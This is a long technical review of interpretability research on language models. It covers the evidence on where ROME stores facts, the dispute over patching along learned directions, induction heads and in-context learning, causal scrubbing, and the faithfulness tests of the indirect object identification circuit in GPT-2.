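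"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The evidence is good for facts inserted by the editing method ROME. Meng and colleagues had already reported that these edits work in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs its own edit. The evidence is weaker for the original weights, because a crude edit may fail to reproduce the form in which training stored a fact. Causal tracing provides stronger evidence against the storage hypothesis, because the traces of grammatical agreement and of many facts did not separate into a middle site for feed-forward blocks and a late one for attention.

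### Patching along a learned direction

Restoring a whole block is an imprecise test because a block carries many kinds of information at once. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding the part that carries one variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method to match a simple causal account of a task to a network in which each variable may be spread over many neurons. Tigges and colleagues used it to find a sentiment direction.

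The researcher first proposes a variable, such as whether two inputs are equal, and works out what the network should answer if that variable took its value from another input. The method then rotates the activations, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with those from the other input and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The researcher has to choose the number of coordinates by hand, a requirement that *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later removed. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the network's answer after the swap matches the prediction.

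When there is only one coordinate, this is the same patch used in the sentiment experiments. It changes an activation only along a single direction *v* of length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not normally use that direction.

Their example is a network that copies its input to its output. Suppose the number travels along a bypass, as it might in the residual stream, and that a feed-forward layer beside it has two activations. The first, *h*₁, always equals the input, but nothing reads it. The second, *h*₂, is always 0, but the output would respond if it changed:

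output = input + 2*h*₂.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in the value along the diagonal direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2) from a run on 5. The layer's activations are (1, 0) in the first run and (5, 0) in the second, so their values along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times *v*, which is (2, 2). The activations become (3, 2) and the output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

| Copied from the run on 5 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
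|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *h*₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The diagonal direction | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The diagonal patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5. It does this by using the variation in *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate *h*₂, which is normally inactive. But copying the entire layer has no effect, because the number normally reaches the output through the bypass.

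In GPT-2 small, a feed-forward block has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such block on a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the preference by 140.7% in full and by 127.5% without the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads. Makelov and colleagues could find effective directions in the feed-forward block even after replacing its weights with random numbers.

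### Rank-one edits as patches

Makelov and colleagues could also make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching along one direction in a feed-forward block. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that doesn't change the block's output, or when they patched the whole block.

ROME is closely related to such patches. Write *x* for the block's current activations and *x*′ for those from the other prompt, and compare what each method adds to the block's output:

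patch: (*v* · *x*′ − *v* · *x*) *W v*

rank-one edit: (*b* · *x*) *a*.

Patching activations along one direction and making a rank-one edit to the weights both take one number from the activations and use it to scale a fixed output vector. For every such patch between two prompts, Makelov and colleagues derived a rank-one edit that has the same effect at the patched token. They also approximated ROME edits by intervening along a single vector of any length. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the vector that the original weights ignore, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

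This explains how ROME can succeed at a layer where the fact is not stored. The edit needs a reading *b* that identifies the subject and an output *a* that pushes the model towards the new answer. Many layers can supply both, whether or not they helped to produce the old answer. Makelov and colleagues don't consider the edit itself spurious, since editing is supposed to change the model. They object only to using a successful edit to infer where the fact was stored.

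### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound explanation may include such directions. They treat the bypass in the copying network as a third activation, *h*₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider the real route. Yet this route fails the test for illusions, because once the part that the output ignores is removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

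The calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, gives an output of 5. The same procedure also gives 5 for the diagonal direction, so the test can distinguish the two only if the bypass and the layer count as separate components. In that case, the only part of the diagonal that matters is *h*₂, and patching *h*₂ does nothing. Makelov and colleagues concede that their conclusion depends on where these boundaries are drawn, since rotating the three activations would make the diagonal the real route. They defend the boundaries in transformers by arguing that attention heads and feed-forward blocks do different kinds of work.

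Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In the task with two names, the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had seen accuracies around 85% in *Interpretability at Scale*. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in preference can also leave the answer unchanged. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves, but the model still favors that name. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components usually contribute to such a task, and that three with this much influence would together change the answer.

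In their experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that training this way may produce a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of distributed alignment search, but it does not save the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, because ROME also fits its edit to one fact at a time.

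The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the two-name task, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, similar to what Makelov and colleagues had found. Both papers also support doing further checks before treating a successful patch along a learned direction as evidence of how the network normally works.

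### Claims about facts in 2025 and 2026

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) still gives the original account of ROME, as a method that first identifies the parameters responsible for a fact by causal tracing. In practice, researchers may skip that step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit without tracing. Given Hase and colleagues' results, this is a reasonable way to edit, but it does not show where the model stored the original judgement.

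Papers on learned directions have become more explicit about what a match establishes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search with a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour, the kind that the diagonal patch exploited. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a perfect interchange score means that every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the proposed algorithm. This condition is demanding, but whether a network meets it depends on the variables and mapping that the researcher chose.

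By the standard that Joshi and colleagues apply to interventions, causal tracing supports the claim that restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's name helps GPT-2 XL recover an answer that noise has removed. To claim that a particular layer stores the fact, researchers need evidence that the original answer depends on that layer's weights and that the same test would fail at other layers. Editing with ROME could not supply this evidence because it succeeded at nearly every layer.

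## Induction heads and in-context learning

Causal tracing started from a model's answers and looked for the components that produced them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had started instead from a small transformer's weights, multiplying them out to see what its attention heads could do. They found heads that continue repeated text and named them induction heads.

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model may read "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up again, two heads in different layers help to complete it:

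1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first "ley" now also records that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head compares the current token with these records. It attends to the position that recorded "urs", which is that of "ley", and raises the logit for "ley".

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A one-layer model cannot combine heads in this way. It can make earlier tokens more likely to recur, but it must rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow the current one.

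### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. The better the current position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more the head attends there, and the value determines what information it moves. Without feed-forward blocks, researchers can multiply the weights along a path through the network. For an induction head this gives two tables, *M* and *C*, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside other paths and a rescaling step, and writing *t*ⱼ for the token at position *j*,

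attention score from position *i* to position *j* = *M*(*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ₋₁)

change in the logit for token *w* after attending to *j* = *C*(*w*, *t*ⱼ).

The score depends on *t*ⱼ₋₁ because the previous-token head has copied that token's information to position *j*. If the head performs induction, both tables should have high values where the two tokens match.

The tables are too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. If *Cv* = λ*v* for some combination of tokens *v* and λ is positive, those tokens raise their own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for every induction head in the model, the eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive. The test could have failed, because the researchers had picked these heads for the strength of their connection to the previous-token head, which does not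 determine the sign of the eigenvalues. The heads also attended to the predicted positions in repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text does not help.

This evidence supports a stated mechanism, which a probe or a successful edit cannot do. It does not prove the mechanism, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-step account was incomplete even for this model.

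### The claim about large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might supply most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text it has already read, without any change to its weights. They measured it with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Loss tends to fall along a text, so their score was

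loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because researchers could not yet read the mechanism from the weights of models with feed-forward blocks. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

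"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" made six arguments and graded each one separately for models of different sizes and types. The table gives the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
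| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| 4. The same heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism could extend to such patterns | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones on these measures | – | – | Analogy |
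| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The first argument rests on an abrupt change early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which makes the right token roughly 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the abrupt change. Olsson and colleagues warned that the two might have a common cause, since models may learn to combine layers in general during this period, which could enable other mechanisms too.

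For the second argument they let each head mix every key with the one before it,

new *k*ⱼ = *s k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Access to the preceding token is therefore enough to produce the improvement in a small model, though a large one may have other means as well.

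"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" got its best evidence from removing attention heads, which showed that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. The paper had no such ablations for its full-scale models, where its evidence came partly from examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head in that model also helped with translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

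Such explicit grading was unusual. The papers on the sentiment neuron, parse trees in BERT and stored facts discuss their limitations, but none contains a comparable table. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they hoped to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it is inconclusive. Later accounts sometimes left out their grades. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) says the work showed that ablating the heads removes most in-context learning, but does not mention that the ablations covered only small models.

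### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that induction heads matter without showing that they work as described. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced a test of the whole description. The name refers to removing every causal relationship that should not matter if the description is right.

The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of the steps that matter and matches each step to a part of the network. The procedure then works back from the output, replacing each activation with one from a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent at that step. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. When the network processes (5, 6, 7), the component's activation may come from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3, but not from (2, 6, 7). Parts that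 the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from any input. Unlike zeros or averages, these activations keep a part's usual range of values and remove only its information about the current input. The procedure makes all these replacements together, and performance should stay the same if the hypothesis is right.

The companion post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model, on text where induction was likely to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when its two induction heads received unrelated text. The score is the share of this difference that a hypothesis recovers:

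(0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160).

In the simple account, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the token before the attended position, and the value only on the attended token. The table shows the percentage recovered when the team tested each part separately and all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
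| 1. Add the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use three consecutive tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Also leave four first-layer heads unaltered | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Instead, simplify three of those heads | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The simple account left out several sources of information. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current position, which changes its representation in a predictable way that induction heads can use. Induction heads also match more than one token. In "Dursley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name. This is consistent with the extra connections that Elhage and colleagues found after fixing their bug.

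Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. At that depth, identical tokens have identical values, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. Hypothesis 4 includes this fact, so it describes the three heads more specifically than hypothesis 3, but it scores 5 points lower. The last refinement covers places where the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern, such as after quotation marks or the word "a".

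In every row, the combined score is within 2 points of the product of the three separate scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36 in the first). Errors compound, so an account with many nearly correct steps can still score badly, and a score of 35% does not mean that about two thirds of the account is false. The team asked some of the researchers behind the induction heads paper to guess the score of the simple account. Their guesses were roughly right, so they had not taken it to be complete.

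The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can miss parts of a network that work against the behaviour. One of its authors later admitted, in comments on the original post, to being unsure what the percentages meant. The same author thought one reason few researchers had adopted the method was that it makes their explanations look bad.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

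Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured few-shot accuracy, meaning how often a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in its prompt. In one task, the label "Foo" marked sequences such as X H X H and "Bar" marked random letters.

With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of sequences correctly. Replacing the outputs of about ten heads, the 1% with the highest prefix-matching scores, with averages lowered accuracy to 59.7%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers lowered it to 85.9%. In another task, each example paired words from two categories, such as a fruit and an animal, and no example shared a word with the question. "Mango monkey" could not appear before the question "mango shark". Ablating the top 3% of heads lowered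 accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% for random heads. Matching repeated words could not have solved this task, so the result supports the view that these heads also match abstract patterns.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as much as ablating the heads did. They acknowledged that their experiments could not show whether other mechanisms contribute.

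### Function-vector heads

Earlier research had found a second kind of head that affects few-shot answers. Researchers average such a head's output over prompts for a task, such as naming opposites. Inserting that average into a prompt with shuffled answers makes the model more likely to answer correctly. The combined output of several of these heads is called a function vector, a compact representation of the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

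Yin and Steinhardt scored every head both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, and took the top 2% for each role. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But heads in either group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other role, so ablating induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. They therefore repeated their ablations while sparing any head in the top 2% for the other role.

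In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy by about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the effects of ablating the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind had a similar effect, which is a reason to distrust Olsson and colleagues' extrapolation from small models to large ones.

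The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring heads on some tasks and testing ablations on others. The bias also cannot explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

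The result weakens Crosbie and Shutova's case because they did not control for the overlap. Their blocking experiment prevented heads from reading the labels in earlier examples, but this does not fully answer the objection because a function-vector head might need those labels too.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads impaired in-context learning more by this measure than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Which heads matter more can therefore depend on how in-context learning is defined.

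The two definitions measure different abilities. A long article repeats names and phrases, and copying them lowers the loss. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the answer "small" has not appeared, so the model cannot copy it. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks, where the right label usually appears in the examples. This may be another reason induction heads looked so important.

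Olsson and colleagues had described both definitions and chosen loss because it does not depend on which tasks are selected, though they noted that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Given later results, their claim about large models remains plausible for loss, but not for few-shot accuracy in general. However, in Yin and Steinhardt's models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind of head had little more effect on loss than ablating random heads, which fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models.

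Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot ability develops. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction heads had high function-vector scores earlier. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training.

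Researchers have also come to use the term "induction head" more loosely. Elhage and colleagues identified the mechanism in the weights, and Olsson and colleagues required both prefix matching and copying. Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, selected heads by their attention pattern alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* defends selecting heads this way by citing evidence that nearly all heads contribute to copying, so a copying score does little to distinguish induction heads from others. But attention shows only where a head gets its information. Olsson and colleagues' translation head, for example, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Ablating heads chosen by attention alone may therefore remove other functions along with the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described.

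## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) started with one behaviour of a real language model and tried to find all the attention heads that produce it. Research on induction heads had started with a mechanism and investigated how much behaviour it explains. The team was from Redwood Research, the group that developed causal scrubbing. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

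They generated prompts from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Their score was the logit difference, which compares the right name with the repeated one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name was more probable than the other name on 99.3% of prompts.

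Three steps are enough to solve the task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and" |
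| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by attending from the second "John" to "and" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
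| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching

Ablating a head changes everything the model computes afterwards, so the result does not show which later components relied on that head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. They paired each prompt with another from the same template that had three different names, so that no name was repeated. To test the connection from a head to a later receiver, the researcher proceeds as follows:

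1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the head set to its activation from the three-name prompt and every other head held at its original activation. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that input, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the head can affect the receiver only directly or through feed-forward blocks. If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection matters.

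Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. With the final logits as the receiver, patching lowered the logit difference most for three heads and raised it most for two. The first three attended to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check whether these three heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the representations of names directly through each head's weights. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. They repeated the step from those heads to find the duplicate-token and induction heads.

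They also asked what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where the repeated name had a different identity or position, and found that two numbers summarise the result well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity.

Position is 1 if the signal about where "John" first appeared is unchanged and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. Identity is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had originally preferred "Mary".

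The account covers only attention heads. The team left all the feed-forward blocks in place while studying the heads. When they ablated every feed-forward block except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. In these criteria, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the part being tested. They ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts from the same template that had three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar of the sentence.

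- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two remain alike when they lose the same heads, so |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head *v* in the circuit makes a difference at least after the removal of some other set *K*, so |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large for some *K*.

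The circuit's score fell within 0.46 of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. But faithfulness to the model's score is a weak criterion by itself. A simpler circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1, even though it left out the backup and negative heads, which affect the output.

The completeness test exposes such omissions. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, as in the max(a, b) example, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but removing that copy breaks the circuit and not the model. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler circuit did badly. However, a search that built the set of removed heads, *K*, one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's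 original score. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. By this measure, the full circuit was about as incomplete as the simpler one, and the team could not explain what was missing.

On minimality, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of *K*, but the size of the change varied widely. Putting back one S-inhibition head after all four had been removed raised the circuit's score from 0.24 to 1.01. For two of the backup heads, the score rose only from 0.41 to 0.45.

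### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for name movers they had missed. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads now wrote the correct name. The negative name movers also suppressed that name less, and one of them now promoted it.

The team selected the eight strongest of the new contributors that did not belong to another class. Four of them behave much like name movers even in the intact model, but with little effect. The others are more varied, and one normally attends to the first "John" and copies that. The team guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

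In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which is how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

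For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

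Suppose a component adds *X* to the right answer's logit and later layers make up 0.7*X* when it is gone. Ablation then measures

*X* − 0.7*X* = 0.3*X*,

and understates the component's contribution in the intact model by a factor of more than three. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that 0.3*X* is usually still large enough to notice. The name movers show that the compensation can be more complete than that.

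Ablation tests whether a model can perform a task without a component, but a researcher may want to know whether the intact model relies on it. GPT-2 performs almost as well without the name movers, even though it relies on them when intact. A large loss after an ablation is still evidence that the model needs the component, subject to the usual doubts about the replacement value, but a small loss is not evidence that the component is idle. To test whether it is idle, researchers have to measure its direct effect, as path patching does, or ablate it together with its possible substitutes. McGrath and colleagues add that models may compensate best for the loss of their most important components.

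### Changing the ablation method

The 87% figure became the best-known result about the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed it with other reasonable methods and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%. They listed six choices an experimenter has to make and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way.

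Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, which fits the description better, gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out.

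Even whether you average before or after dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores on the real data.

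Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average did not show. Under the same method, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably on prompts where the model barely preferred either name. A circuit can match the model on average even if it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, because the errors cancel out.

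Miller and colleagues argue that for some of the six choices no option is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to work that out. Setting the same heads to zero removes this information, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that the next word is a name. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the ablation that produced it, and the 87% is the result of one such test.

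### Statistical tests of the circuit

A score of 87% also lacks a baseline, since it does not say how well other subsets of the network would do. In Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, the team turned criteria much like the three above into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
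- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

Two circuits that engineers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a toy model passed the independence and minimality tests, while the IOI circuit failed all three.

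The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that does slightly worse on nearly every prompt fails it. The minimality failure is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which allowed other heads to be removed before measuring each head's contribution. Backup heads pass that test but contribute little while the name movers are working.

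The IOI circuit matched the model more closely than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. The 26 heads are clearly not an arbitrary selection, even though the circuit does not contain exactly what an ideal circuit would.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the model discards every name that occurs twice, it should struggle when both names in a prompt occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day," which repeated the second name. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, whose name already occurred twice, the figure was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had used their account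 of the circuit to predict a weakness of the model correctly, but the account did not explain why the model still got most of these prompts right.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The table gives logit differences for sentences in which "Mary" occurs once, twice or three times and "John" always occurs twice.

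| Occurrences of "Mary" | Model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where the circuit's own algorithm should have failed, with a faithfulness of 259% when "Mary" appeared three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The 2022 circuit connects only the second "John" to the duplicate-detecting heads, because the original prompts repeated no other name. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which removes the repetition of "Mary" from these heads' input. They can then flag only "John", so the circuit gets the right answer.

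In the full model, some of these heads respond about equally to both repeated names. One S-inhibition head, for instance, attends equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to search for new circuits and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits added 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. These additions cut the gap between the circuit's score and the model's from 1.95 to 0.25 when "Mary" appeared three times, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 when it appeared twice. Finding the same heads again is good evidence that they do similar work on sentences other than those used to discover them. The rule "discard any repeated name" fared less well, because it doesn't specify which name to discard when both are repeated. The order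 of the names seems to matter, since the model did better when "Mary" came first and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name appears first. How the model finally chooses is still unknown.

### Automated circuit discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand is laborious, so researchers have tried to automate it. ACDC, a method from 2023, works back from the output, ablating each connection in turn and dropping those that make little difference. Such methods have the same problems as ablation itself. McGrath and colleagues, who came across self-repair while working on a similar algorithm, warn that ranking components by their total effect misrepresents the intact network.

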